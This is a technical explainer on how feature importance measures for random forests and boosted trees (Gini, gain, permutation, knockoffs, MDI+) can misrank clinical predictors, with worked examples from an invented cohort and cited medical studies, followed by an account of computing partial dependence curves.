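Suppose the first boosted tree has two levels, splitting the cohort on blood pressure and then splitting both groups on the statin. Using squared error for the gain, the scores are:

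| Measure | Blood pressure | Statin |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gain per split | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 |
| Total coverage | 100 | 100 |

Blood pressure ranks higher on gain, the statin ranks higher on split count, and they tie on coverage. Rankings also depend on whether importance is totalled or averaged over splits. XGBoost can report either, and averaging favours a predictor that the trees use rarely but that has a large effect when they do.

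Split count is the least informative of these measures for clinical predictors. A yes/no predictor can appear only once on any path through a tree, while age or creatinine can appear repeatedly with different cut points. Many small adjustments for age could therefore outnumber a few splits on a decisive test result. Readers need to know which measure a paper used, and the label "XGBoost feature importance" doesn't specify it.

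### How gain can fall when a predictor matters more

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that gain and split count are both inconsistent, meaning that a predictor's score can go down when the model changes to rely more on it. They demonstrated this with two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough.

The first model predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second makes the same predictions but adds 10 for any patient with a cough, so cough clearly matters more than before. Because of this, the second tree splits on cough first, whereas the first tree splits on fever first. Each of the four combinations of symptoms has the same number of patients, and both trees fit their data perfectly. An earlier version of the work, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*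 (2017), specifies that gain here means the reduction in mean squared error, which gives these scores:

| Model | First split | Gain for fever | Gain for cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for both symptoms | Fever | 400 | 800 |
| The same, plus 10 for cough | Cough | 800 | 625 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 even though its effect grew, and in the second model it scores below fever despite having the larger effect. This happens because the symptoms matter mostly in combination. The first split separates patients only moderately well, and the gain from completing the combination goes to the second split. Moving cough to the top of the tree therefore lowers its gain by more than the extra 10 points raise it.

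Lundberg and colleagues conclude that gain and split count are not reliable measures of overall importance. Of the measures they compared, only permutation importance and scores based on SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the predictors, were consistent. The same objection applies to Gini importance, since it also sums improvements that depend on the order of the splits.

The example shows that gain can misrank predictors, but not how often this happens in real models. Averaging over both possible orders would solve the problem here. Fever and cough would both score 600 in the first model, and in the second fever would score 600 and cough 825. A forest that draws one candidate predictor at random for each split roughly does this averaging, so it is better protected than a boosted model that considers every predictor at every split. Misranking matters because researchers often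 use gain to decide which predictors to keep, as *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes.

### The 2026 correction in scikit-learn

In June 2026, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) corrected an error in GradientBoostingClassifier and GradientBoostingRegressor. Their default criterion, "friedman_mse", had computed impurity values with the wrong scaling, "leading to unexpected trees in some cases". Both programs now use squared error, which is equivalent apart from the scaling error, and scikit-learn is phasing out the setting for choosing between the two criteria.

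The release notes do not mention importance scores, but the older code suggests that the error did not directly distort them. In version 1.4.2, preserved in Debian's *_criterion.pyx*, each node's impurity was the ordinary squared error. Only the figure for a split's improvement was scaled differently, because the program did not divide it by the total number of patients. For the first split on blood pressure, it would have been 1.5 instead of 0.015. The importance function, quoted in a notebook hosted by Jupyter, used the node impurities, not this figure.

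The error would therefore have changed the scores only if it changed the trees, which could happen when a user set a minimum improvement for splits. With a minimum of 0.1, the old program would have accepted the split on blood pressure, while the corrected one would reject it. The default minimum was zero, so scores from models with default settings were probably unaffected. Anyone who set a minimum should refit the model before comparing its scores with those from the new version.

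## Why importance rankings can be wrong

Gini importance favours predictors with many possible cut points, increases when a predictor fits chance patterns in the training patients, and is divided among correlated predictors in ways that have little to do with medicine. Clinical records make all three problems likely. They mix yes/no diagnoses with laboratory values recorded to two decimal places, and many of a patient's measurements are correlated. Statisticians have developed several corrections, but most don't fix all three problems.

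### Predictors with many cut points

The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a predictor with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck. A yes/no predictor such as statin use has one possible split. Age can have dozens, one between each pair of neighbouring ages in the cohort. A predictor with unordered categories can have far more, because some programs, including R's randomForest, consider every way of dividing the categories into two groups. Four categories can be divided in 7 ways, ten in 511 and twenty in 524,287.

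In the invented cohort, splitting on a yes/no predictor unrelated to death would lower Gini impurity by about 0.003 on average, a tenth of the reduction from blood pressure. The chance of a reduction greater than 0.012 would be about 5%. An unrelated predictor with four categories can be split into two groups in seven ways. If the seven splits were independent, the chance that at least one would lower impurity by more than 0.012 would be about 30%. Because the splits overlap, the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

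Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested importance measures on simulated data in which no predictor was related to the outcome. Each dataset had 120 observations, a binary outcome assigned at random with equal probability, and five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. An unbiased measure would give all five the same average score. Over 1,000 repetitions, Gini importance was much higher on average for the continuous predictor and those with many categories.

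The two-category predictor was then made informative, so that the outcome occurred in 30% of one group and 70% of the other. A difference that large would be obvious in a simple table. Gini importance still failed to pick out the predictor, whose average score was only slightly higher than when it had been uninformative.

Deeper trees can cause Gini importance to rank a useful predictor below irrelevant ones. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2020) reports a simulation with 1,000 observations and ten predictors, which had between 2 and 11 possible values. Only the two-valued predictor was related to the outcome, which occurred in 45% of one of its groups and 55% of the other. With trees up to ten levels deep, Gini importance ranked this predictor last in all 100 repetitions.

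Gini importance has a related bias among predictors with the same number of categories. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) simulated genetic variants that had no effect and found that common variants scored higher than rare ones. Gini importance is probably biased against rare diagnoses in the same way. Most small nodes deep in a tree contain no patients with the rare diagnosis, so the algorithm cannot use it to split those nodes.

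### Choosing the predictor before the cut point

Strobl and colleagues recommended a different kind of forest, available in R as cforest. At each node, it first tests each candidate predictor's association with the outcome, using a p-value that accounts for the predictor's number of categories. It selects the predictor with the smallest p-value and only then looks for a cut point.

This removed most of the bias, but some remained because bootstrap samples introduce their own. The repeated patients in each sample exaggerate chance associations, especially for predictors with many categories. Growing each tree on about 63% of the patients, drawn without replacement, corrects this.

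Because cforest does not use Gini impurity, its predictors are usually ranked by permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy after shuffling a predictor's values among the out-of-bag patients. A useless predictor scores about zero on average, and scores below zero if shuffling happens to improve the predictions.

The ranking can be wrong even when useless predictors score zero on average. In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the permutation scores of useless predictors varied more from one dataset to the next when the predictors had many categories. A useless predictor with 20 categories could therefore come first in a single analysis. The table shows how often the informative predictor came first among the five predictors.

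| Outcome rate in the two groups | Ordinary forest, bootstrap samples | cforest, no replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, the ordinary forest did no better than picking one of the five predictors at random. The bias also made its predictions worse. For the strongest effect, the ordinary forest misclassified 40% of new observations, compared with 34% for cforest. The best possible error rate was 30%.

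### Credit for fitting noise

Even if every predictor were yes/no, Gini importance would give useless predictors positive scores, because it scores splits on the same patients used to choose them. No split can increase impurity among those patients, so splits on a useless predictor add to its score and never subtract from it.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *MDI+*, calculated how much noise adds to a predictor's importance score when the structure of the tree is fixed in advance. On the variance scale, noise raises the expected score by σ²/n for each split on the predictor, where σ² is the variance that no predictor can explain and n is the number of patients. In the invented cohort, σ² averages 0.133, so each split adds about 0.0027 on the Gini scale, which is twice as large. Ten splits on a useless predictor would add 0.027, which is as high as the score for blood pressure in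 that cohort. The increase would be even larger in a real tree, because its cut points are chosen to fit the data.

The amount that chance differences add to Gini importance does not depend on the size of the node. These differences are larger in small nodes, but splits there carry less weight, and the two effects cancel out. The many splits near the bottom of a deep tree can therefore contribute a large share of the total importance.

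Li and colleagues proved a limit on this noise credit for trees that choose their own splits. They added up the importance of all the predictors unrelated to the outcome and considered the tree in which that total was largest. Its expected value is at most

C · d · log(np) / m,

where d is the maximum depth, m is the minimum number of patients in a leaf, n is the number of patients, p is the number of predictors, and C is a constant.

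The limit falls as the minimum leaf size m rises because averages over more patients fluctuate less. The rest of the formula comes from the number of patient groups a tree could form, which is at most (np)^d. With more groups to choose from, the best result produced by chance will look stronger. Raising the minimum leaf size from 5 to 50 and halving the depth would make the limit 20 times smaller. The number of predictors matters much less. With 1,000 patients, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises the limit by only 50%.

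An upper limit could be too loose to be useful, so Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit. When nothing predicts the outcome and the leaves are not too small, the worst tree's expected noise credit is at least log(p)/(Cm), so leaf size does control this noise credit. For predictors with a bounded number of categories, log(np) in the upper limit shrinks to log(p), which fits the earlier finding that predictors with few cut points collect less noise.

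Li and colleagues expect the importance credited to useless predictors to be very small once each leaf holds more than about √n patients, or 100 patients in a study of 10,000. Larger leaves also lower the scores of useful predictors, but much more slowly in their simulations. Researchers cannot use the formula to subtract the noise from a published score, because the value of C is unknown. The formula also assumes that the useless predictors are independent of the useful ones, which is rarely true of clinical data.

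Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, gives a simple example of Gini importance being assigned to noise. He predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID number. Gini importance ranked the ID number third of the four, both before and after he shuffled the ID numbers at random.

### A stroke model and an adenoma model

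*Development and validation of a machine learning model to predict stroke risk* (Huang and Liu, 2025) used a US health survey of 9,922 people, 358 of whom had already had a stroke. Its forest had 16 predictors. The table shows the importance scores for some of them, along with their averages or percentages in people with and without a past stroke.

| Predictor | Gini importance | Permutation importance | Past stroke | No stroke |
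|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 116.0 | 19.1 | 75 kg | 77 kg |
| Height | 107.7 | 22.3 | 164 cm | 167 cm |
| Age | 105.4 | 9.2 | 70 years | 49 years |
| Sex | 17.6 | 21.9 | 53% men | 46% men |
| Hypertension | 16.6 | −12.6 | 68% | 28% |
| Heart failure | 16.0 | 12.6 | 18% | 3% |

The Gini ranking exactly follows the number of values each predictor can take. The three continuous predictors rank highest, followed by race (five categories, score 37.5) and then the twelve yes/no predictors (scores from 7.6 to 17.6). Weight ranks above age, although the two groups differed by 2 kg in weight and by 21 years in age.

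Much of the importance in these scores also comes from splits that fit noise. The scores add up to 530, out of a maximum of about 690, which is the impurity of the whole sample in the units that R's randomForest uses. The trees therefore explained about 77% of the variation in past stroke in their own training data. But a model built from the predictors that the forest selected had an AUC of only 0.612, while a regression on age, hypertension, heart failure, heart attack and angina reached 0.843.

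Hypertension also scores low on permutation importance. Its score of −12.6 means that the forest became more accurate when the researchers shuffled people's hypertension status. But in the regression, hypertension was associated with 2.42 times the odds of a past stroke.

The likely explanation is that permutation importance is usually based on the number of correct yes/no classifications, which is a poor measure for a rare outcome. In this survey, 8.2% of people with hypertension had had a stroke, compared with 1.7% of the others. The first rate is about five times the second, but both are far below the 50% at which a forest would classify someone as a stroke case. Using hypertension could therefore add a few false alarms without identifying many more strokes.

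The invented cohort shows the same problem. No group has a predicted risk above 0.50, so the model classifies everyone as a survivor and is right for 80 of the 100 patients. Shuffling blood pressure changes none of those classifications, so its accuracy-based permutation importance is zero. But the shuffling raises the mean squared error of the predicted risks from 0.133 to 0.157. For clinical risk models, it makes more sense to calculate permutation importance from squared error, log loss or the AUC than from accuracy.

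The size of −12.6 means little because R's randomForest, by default, divides each permutation score by a measure of its variability, and the result depends on the number of trees. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the magnitude of these scaled scores. They also recommend repeating the calculation with different random seeds, because each shuffle gives a slightly different result.

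The gap between continuous and yes/no predictors is just as wide in Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Risk factors associated with colorectal adenomas and the formulation of prediction models*. They studied 2,437 patients with colorectal polyps and tried to distinguish adenomas, which can become cancerous, from harmless polyps. The comparisons in the table use the 1,707 patients in their training set and show medians for the continuous predictors.

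| Predictor | Gini importance | Adenoma | Other polyp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 89.8 | 60 years | 57 years |
| Triglyceride-glucose index | 86.2 | 8.58 | 8.49 |
| LDL cholesterol | 76.9 | 2.99 mmol/L | 2.97 mmol/L |
| Sex | 13.2 | 59% men | 46% men |
| Smoking history | 8.2 | 24% | 17% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores of sex and smoking to the method, because random forests favour continuous predictors with many potential splitting points. They are probably right, but the same bias would inflate the score for LDL cholesterol. LDL scored almost six times as high as sex, although its levels were practically the same in both groups (P = 0.724), while being male multiplied the odds of an adenoma by 1.62 after adjustment for other factors.

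Yu and colleagues treat the high importance scores for age, the triglyceride-glucose index and LDL as support for a separate regression that also selected them. LDL may improve prediction when combined with other predictors, but its high score is weak evidence of this because the measure favours any continuous predictor. The regression had an AUC of 0.607 in the held-out validation patients.

### Scoring splits on out-of-bag patients

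Simply recalculating Gini impurity on the out-of-bag patients, who had no part in choosing the splits, does not fix the problem, as Li and colleagues point out. Any difference in death rates between the two sides of a split lowers impurity, even if it is due to chance or goes in the opposite direction from the difference in the training patients.

Zhou and Hooker solved this by comparing the two sets of patients. They define a node's impurity as the chance that a training patient and an out-of-bag patient, each drawn at random from it, had different outcomes. If p is the death rate among the training patients and p′ the rate among the out-of-bag patients, this is

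p + p′ − 2pp′.

When both sets of patients divide in the same proportions at a split, the fall in impurity works out as

2 w_L w_R (r_L − r_R)(r′_L − r′_R),

where r_L and r_R are the training death rates on the two sides and r′_L and r′_R are the out-of-bag rates. Ordinary Gini importance has the square of the training difference in place of this product.

Suppose a useless predictor splits a node in half, and by chance 30% of the training patients on one side died and 10% on the other. Ordinary Gini importance gives it 0.020. If the out-of-bag death rate is 20% on both sides, the new measure gives it zero. If the out-of-bag rates are reversed, to 10% and 30%, the new measure gives it −0.020, but recalculating Gini impurity on the out-of-bag patients would give it +0.020 again.

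Zhou and Hooker proved that a useless predictor's expected score is zero if the predictor is unrelated to the outcome within every group that a tree could form. Scores still vary more around zero for predictors with many categories, so one of these predictors can rank high by chance in a single analysis. The proof does not cover a predictor that is merely correlated with a real cause, because such a predictor does not meet the condition.

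Li and colleagues instead recalculate the covariance between a predictor's contributions and the outcomes, using only the out-of-bag patients. Zhou and Hooker say this reduces the bias without removing it. Loecher (2020) showed in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* that both methods are special cases of a formula that penalizes nodes where the training and out-of-bag death rates differ.

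### Shuffled predictors and shuffled outcomes

Another approach is to estimate the score a predictor would get if it were useless, then subtract it. Nembrini and colleagues do this within a single forest. The program shuffles the order of the patients once, which gives every predictor a shuffled copy with the same values but no link to the outcome. At each split, it draws candidates from both the real predictors and the copies. A split on a real predictor adds to that predictor's score, and a split on its copy subtracts from it.

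In simulations with useless predictors of many types, these corrected Gini scores were centred on zero. They also take little extra computing time. In a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease with 364 people and 380,157 variants, computing the corrected scores took about 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for ordinary Gini importance and 6 hours for permutation importance.

With the correction, some of the forest's splits use shuffled data, so Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for the predictions. The published ranking therefore describes a different forest from the one doctors would use.

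The corrected scores can also provide p-values. A useless predictor is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the negative scores show how far from zero a score can fall by chance. The method flips their signs and counts how many are at least as large as the score being tested. This works for thousands of genes, most of which are irrelevant. A clinical model with 16 predictors might have three negative scores or none, which is too few, so it would need a slower test that regrows the forest many times on shuffled data.

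Shuffling the outcome instead of the predictors gives a comparison for all the predictors at once. Bruni, Prosperi and colleagues (2011), in *A computational approach to identify point mutations associated with occult hepatitis B*, compared 41 viral genomes from patients with a hard-to-detect form of hepatitis B with 162 from patients with the usual form. They grew 30 forests on the real outcomes and 30 on shuffled ones, then used a t-test to find genome positions whose Gini scores differed between the two sets.

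Comparing against shuffled outcomes accounts well for the number of categories, because each predictor keeps its own values in both sets of forests. The t-test is less convincing because all 30 real forests used the same 203 genomes, so they differ only through the algorithm's random draws. With enough forests, a tiny chance association in those genomes would become statistically significant. A better test would count how often a shuffled dataset produces a score as high as the real one.

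### How well the corrections work

Li et al. and Loecher tested several of these measures on nearly the same simulation. It had 1,000 observations and 50 predictors, each with 2 to 51 possible values. Five of the ten predictors with the fewest values affected the outcome, and the other 45 were noise. The AUC here is the chance that a useful predictor ranks above a noise predictor.

| Measure | AUC in Li and colleagues | AUC in Loecher |
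|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gini importance | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gini impurity recalculated on out-of-bag patients | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Corrected Gini importance of Nembrini and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Out-of-bag measure of Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.78 |

An AUC of 0.12 is much worse than guessing, and reversing the Gini ranking would have worked better than any of the corrections. The simulation is deliberately hard, with fully grown trees and useful predictors that all have few values. But many clinical datasets are rather similar, with decisive yes/no diagnoses among dozens of laboratory values.

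The out-of-bag measure developed by Li and colleagues reached 0.76 in their own test. Permutation importance did poorly because the outcome was hard to predict, and when a forest is barely accurate, shuffling even a useful predictor reduces accuracy only slightly. Loecher's forests considered 3 candidates at each split, while Li and colleagues' forests considered 10, which may explain some of the difference between the columns.

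Loecher reached 0.92 with a version of the Zhou and Hooker measure that increases the impurity of small nodes. In his other paper, he found that the same adjustment brings back a bias related to the number of categories, so this result doesn't make it the best general method. The adjustment probably penalizes predictors with many values, which would have helped in this simulation because most of those predictors were useless.

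Rankings based on SHAP values can be wrong too, although Lundberg and colleagues found SHAP values to be consistent. In Loecher's Titanic model, SHAP values also gave importance to the passenger ID number.

### Correlated predictors

All the predictors in that simulation were independent, which is almost never true of patients. Suppose the invented cohort's records contained a second blood pressure reading identical to the first. If each split considers one randomly drawn predictor, two thirds of the trees now split first on one of the readings and one third on the statin. Blood pressure and the statin both scored 0.027 without the duplicate, but now each reading scores 0.014 and the statin scores 0.026. The statin appears nearly twice as important as either reading, although the patients and their predicted risks are the same.

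A predictor can also gain importance because it is correlated with another predictor. Suppose 36 of the 40 patients with low blood pressure had cold hands, as did 6 of the 60 with normal pressure, and cold hands had no other connection with death. A first split on cold hands would lower impurity by about 0.019, almost two thirds of the reduction from a split on blood pressure. The association between cold hands and death is real, so testing the split on out-of-bag patients would confirm the reduction. Nembrini and colleagues acknowledge that correlation may also affect their corrected scores, but did not test this.

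Permutation importance is also hard to interpret when variables are correlated. If the program shuffles one of two identical readings, only the trees that used that reading are affected, so its score is lower than it would be without the duplicate. But the score is still above zero, although a forest refitted without that reading would predict just as well. Whether the score is too low or too high therefore depends on whether the question is how well the reading predicts risk or how much it adds to the other variables. Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, with one reading low and the other normal, and the forest's predictions for them may be unreliable. Partial dependence plots have a similar problem.

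### Knockoffs and the Sleep Heart Health Study

Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023) illustrate this problem with clinical data in *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*. They tested permutation importance, not Gini importance, so their results do not directly show how Gini importance would have behaved. They used 157 predictors from the Sleep Heart Health Study, a US study of older adults, to predict stroke within five years among 4,512 people who had never had one. Of these people, 124 went on to have a stroke.

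The two predictors ranked highest by permutation importance were the lung function measures forced vital capacity (the total air a person can blow out) and forced expiratory volume (the amount blown out in a set time). Age, height and a history of coronary angioplasty came next. The two lung measures had a correlation of 0.94, the second highest of any pair of predictors in the data.

Wallace and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on knockoffs. A knockoff is a simulated predictor that has about the same correlations with the other predictors as the real one, but no link of its own to the outcome. For each predictor, they grew one forest with the real version and another with the knockoff in its place, then compared the two forests on people held back for testing. The difference measures what the predictor adds to the information in the others.

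Neither lung measure stood out in this comparison. Diastolic blood pressure was one of the strongest individual predictors, and age and years of smoking also predicted well. These three are much more familiar risk factors for stroke than the lung measures, but Wallace and colleagues rightly warn that an intuitive result can still be wrong.

Correlation may not be the only reason the ranking changed, because a different classification threshold alone could have reordered the predictors. The permutation ranking used overall accuracy and classified people as stroke cases at a predicted risk of 50%, which hardly anyone would reach when fewer than 3% had a stroke. The knockoff ranking used a threshold of about 3% and separate measures of sensitivity, the share of strokes identified, and specificity, the share of people without a stroke correctly classified.

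The knockoff results also rest on very few strokes. Replacing diastolic blood pressure with its knockoff lowered sensitivity by 0.032, or four of the 124 strokes. The largest drop, for all the medications together, was 0.056, or seven strokes. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and a different random split of the data might well rank the variables differently.

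Another concern is that the knockoffs were all simulated as continuous, normally distributed values, although many of the real predictors were yes/no answers, such as whether a person took a particular drug. A continuous knockoff has far more cut points than the yes/no predictor it replaces, so the second forest has more noise to fit, which could make yes/no predictors look more useful than they are. The forest stopped splitting groups of fewer than about 360 people, which should limit the effect.

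Even with perfect knockoffs, a predictor's importance score measures only what it adds to the other predictors. If two predictors carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other, so both can score close to zero even when that information is vital. A doctor who saw low scores for two measures of lung function might wrongly conclude that lung function had no connection with stroke.

### Scoring predictors in groups

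Wallace and colleagues dealt with interchangeable predictors by also testing them in groups. They sorted the 157 predictors into seven broad domains, such as medications and sleep measurements, and then into 26 narrower ones, and replaced all the predictors in a group with knockoffs together. They do not list lung function, one of the narrower groups, among the strongest.

Grouping helps Gini importance too. In the cohort with the duplicated reading, the two blood pressure scores add up to 0.028, slightly more than the statin's 0.026, which is close to the result without the duplicate. But adding scores also adds the credit each variable gets from noise, so a group of twenty useless laboratory values could outrank a single important diagnosis. Corrected scores would avoid this. A group score also cannot show which member matters, and someone has to choose the groups, ideally before seeing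 the results.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that Gini importance favours predictors that have low correlation with the others. Their alternative, MDI+, addresses this by replacing the ordinary linear regression underlying Gini importance with one that shrinks large coefficients. It also adds the predictor's original values as a linear term and measures the fit on patients outside the training sample.

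In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, MDI+ overcame the biases against correlated predictors and those with few distinct values. They also applied it to drug responses in cancer cells and to subtypes of breast cancer, where its top-ranked genes were more stable than those from other measures. MDI+ is flexible, but analysts must choose the type of regression and the measure of fit. Agarwal and colleagues provide a procedure for this, but readers need to know what the analysts chose before comparing two rankings.

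Computing time is another obstacle to better methods. Each knockoff comparison requires a new forest, and in the Sleep Heart Health Study one comparison took 52 minutes on average. All 111 would have taken four days on a single processor. Gini importance requires almost no computation beyond training the forest, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### What medical papers report

Wallace and colleagues also reviewed 50 health research papers from 2022 that cited Breiman's paper on random forests. Forty-three used a forest in their main analysis, and 23 reported importance scores. Wallace and colleagues judged that 22 of those 23 used a seriously flawed approach. Thirteen relied at least partly on the standard permutation scores, and one on how deep in the trees each predictor appeared. The other eight did not say which measure they used, so counting them as flawed is partly a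 guess, though readers could not have interpreted their rankings anyway.

The one paper that passed used Boruta, which repeatedly compares each predictor with shuffled copies. But Boruta does not guarantee a correct result. Huang and Liu also applied it to their stroke survey, and it rejected hypertension and diabetes as unimportant.

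## How a partial dependence curve is computed

Partial dependence shows the direction of a predictor's effect, which Gini importance does not show. An analyst sets one predictor to the same value for every patient, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the model's predicted risks. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve.

### The same value for every patient

Suppose f is the fitted model and x_i is everything recorded about patient i except the predictor of interest. The partial dependence at the value v is

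PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, x_i),

where the sum covers all n patients. The outcomes do not appear in this formula, so deaths affect the curve only through their effect on the fitted model.

In the invented cohort, 40 patients were not taking a statin and 60 were. If everyone's blood pressure is set to low, the model predicts a risk of 0.50 for the 40 patients without a statin and 0.20 for the 60 with one. The average is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32. With everyone set to normal pressure, the average is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11. The calculation for the statin works the same way, using the 40 patients with low pressure and the 60 with normal pressure.

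| Value given to every patient | Partial dependence | Death rate among patients who really had that value |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal pressure | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| No statin | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Statin | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The two predictors have equal Gini importance and each changes the average predicted risk by 0.21, but low pressure raises the risk and the statin lowers it.

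Waljee, Wallace and colleagues (2019) followed this procedure with a forest of 500 trees in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models in Prediction of Remission*. They studied 401 patients with Crohn disease who were taking the drug ustekinumab, and predicted which of them would be in remission after week 42. The average predicted chance of remission rose steeply with lower C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, at weeks 3, 6 and 8. That model had an average AUC of 0.78 in test patients. They also drew curves for a model that used only measurements from the start of treatment, and its curves for weight and platelet count had no consistent direction. That model's average AUC was 0.56, little better than guessing, so those curves provide very little evidence about Crohn disease.

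### Why not use the observed death rates?

The observed death rates differ by 0.25 between low and normal pressure, more than the 0.21 from partial dependence. Half of the patients with low pressure were taking a statin, and two thirds of those with normal pressure were, so part of the observed difference comes from the statin. Partial dependence removes that part by using the same mix of patients, 60% of them on a statin, for both pressure levels.

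Friedman considered an alternative, averaging the predictions of patients who actually have each value, but objected that the result would also reflect the predictor's associations with other predictors. Suppose a model ignored blood pressure and gave a risk 0.15 lower to anyone on a statin. Patients with low pressure would still have an average predicted risk 0.025 higher than the others, because fewer of them take the drug. The partial dependence on blood pressure would correctly be flat.

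If a predictor's effect adds to the effects of the others, or multiplies them, partial dependence gives the complete shape of that effect. Averaging the model's predictions over just the patients who have each value gives the same shape only if the predictor is independent of the others.

The calculation can create unrealistic patients, although it doesn't in the invented cohort, where all four combinations exist. The difference of 0.21 describes the model's predictions and is not an estimate of the effect of treating low blood pressure.

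### One curve for each patient

Before averaging, the algorithm computes a predicted risk for every patient at every value of the feature. Joining one patient's risks gives that patient's individual curve. In the invented cohort, starting a statin lowers the predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.20 for each of the 40 patients with low pressure, and from 0.20 to 0.05 for each of the 60 with normal pressure. The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves, so it falls by 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.21.

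Friedman suggested drawing such curves for a few randomly chosen patients, to see how much the predictor's effect varied around the average. With hundreds of patients, the curves start at different heights and are hard to tell apart. scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* describes subtracting each curve's first value so that they all start at zero. The 100 curves for the statin would then form two lines, one falling to −0.30 and the other to −0.15.

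### Choosing the values and marking the patients

A yes/no predictor has only two values, so two bars show its partial dependence better than a line. A predictor with several categories gets one bar for each. If the model stores the categories as separate yes/no inputs, the analyst has to change those inputs together, or the calculation will include patients who belong to two categories at once.

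Computing the curve for a predictor like age or CRP requires choosing a grid of values. By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* uses 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The randomForest package uses up to 51 equally spaced points between the lowest and highest values, according to Debian's copy of *partialPlot.R*.

Equal spacing works badly for skewed laboratory results. Three quarters of the Crohn patients had a CRP of about 32 mg/L or less at the start. If the highest value had been 200, more than 40 of the 51 points would have covered the remaining quarter. Waljee and colleagues avoided this by using every recorded value, or 50 quantiles when there were more than 50 values. Scikit-learn's default leaves out the most extreme tenth of patients, which is a problem for clinical use because they may be the sickest.

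The curve of a tree ensemble is a series of steps, because a prediction can change only at a tree's cut points. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, therefore propose computing the curve at every cut point the trees use for the plotted predictor. In a model of fraudulent card payments, 66 cut points reproduced the curve for the payment amount exactly, while 100 evenly spaced values missed some of its jumps. Evenly spaced values could also miss jumps in hospital data, where a laboratory may record every result below its detection limit as the limit itself, and a model can learn a different risk for that single value.

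Marks along the horizontal axis show how the patients' values are distributed. Friedman placed them at the deciles, the nine values that divide the patients into ten equal groups. In a study of 401 patients, about 40 have values above the last mark, so a steep rise there may depend on a few outcomes. Readers can't judge this from a curve without marks.

### Two predictors at once

The same algorithm works for a pair of predictors. It sets both to chosen values for every patient and averages the predicted risks. A contour plot or coloured grid usually shows the results. The invented cohort has only two predictors, so the averages are the model's own four predicted risks of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05.

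Comparing the joint result with the two separate curves shows how much the predictors interact. The average predicted risk in the cohort is 0.20. Low pressure and the absence of a statin each raise it by 0.12, so the combination would have a risk of 0.44 if the predictors did not interact. The joint result is 0.50, and the extra 0.06 is the interaction.

An interaction can be much stronger than this. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemical components. Gallium hardly affected the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest, but affected it more as zirconium increased. A single curve for gallium would have averaged these different effects together.

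Inspecting every pair of predictors is rarely practical, because a model with 20 predictors has 190 pairs. Researchers usually plot only pairs of highly ranked predictors, so an error in the importance ranking can determine which interactions they see.

### A shortcut through the trees

Friedman also proposed a faster way to estimate partial dependence, using only the trees and the number of training patients in each branch. The method starts at the top of a tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the chosen predictor, it follows the branch that matches the chosen value. At a split on any other predictor, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight by the share of training patients who went down each one. It then takes the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves it reaches.

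The shortcut can give the wrong result even in the invented cohort. In the tree that splits on blood pressure first, setting the pressure to low leads the shortcut to the low-pressure node, where half of the patients take a statin, and it returns 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35. The correct figure is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32, because 60% of the whole cohort takes a statin. For normal pressure, the shortcut returns 0.10 instead of 0.11. The shortcut's two values are the observed death rates, which partial dependence was meant to improve on.

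For the statin, the same tree gives the correct values of 0.32 and 0.11, because the split on blood pressure comes first and so applies to the whole cohort. A tree that splits on the statin first gives the correct values for blood pressure but the wrong ones for the statin. A forest with equal numbers of both trees would give 0.335 and 0.105 for each predictor. The shortcut therefore mixes two averages, in proportions that depend on the order of the splits.

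*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) proves with a small example that even unlimited data does not solve this problem. Two trees make identical predictions but split on their two predictors in opposite orders. For the same value of the same predictor, the shortcut gives the correct answer of −0.5 in one tree and 5 in the other. The error depends on correlation between the predictors, and it also disappears if every tree has only one split.

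Liu and colleagues compared the shortcut with the exact method on XGBoost models fitted to 96 public datasets. They used partial dependence to separate each model into the effects of single predictors and of combinations of predictors, and measured the average size of each effect. In 33 datasets, the shortcut changed the size of at least one leading effect by more than 30%. In a census survey used to predict high income, the exact method found that being of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands beyond the separate effects of age and marriage, but the shortcut did not find this additional effect.

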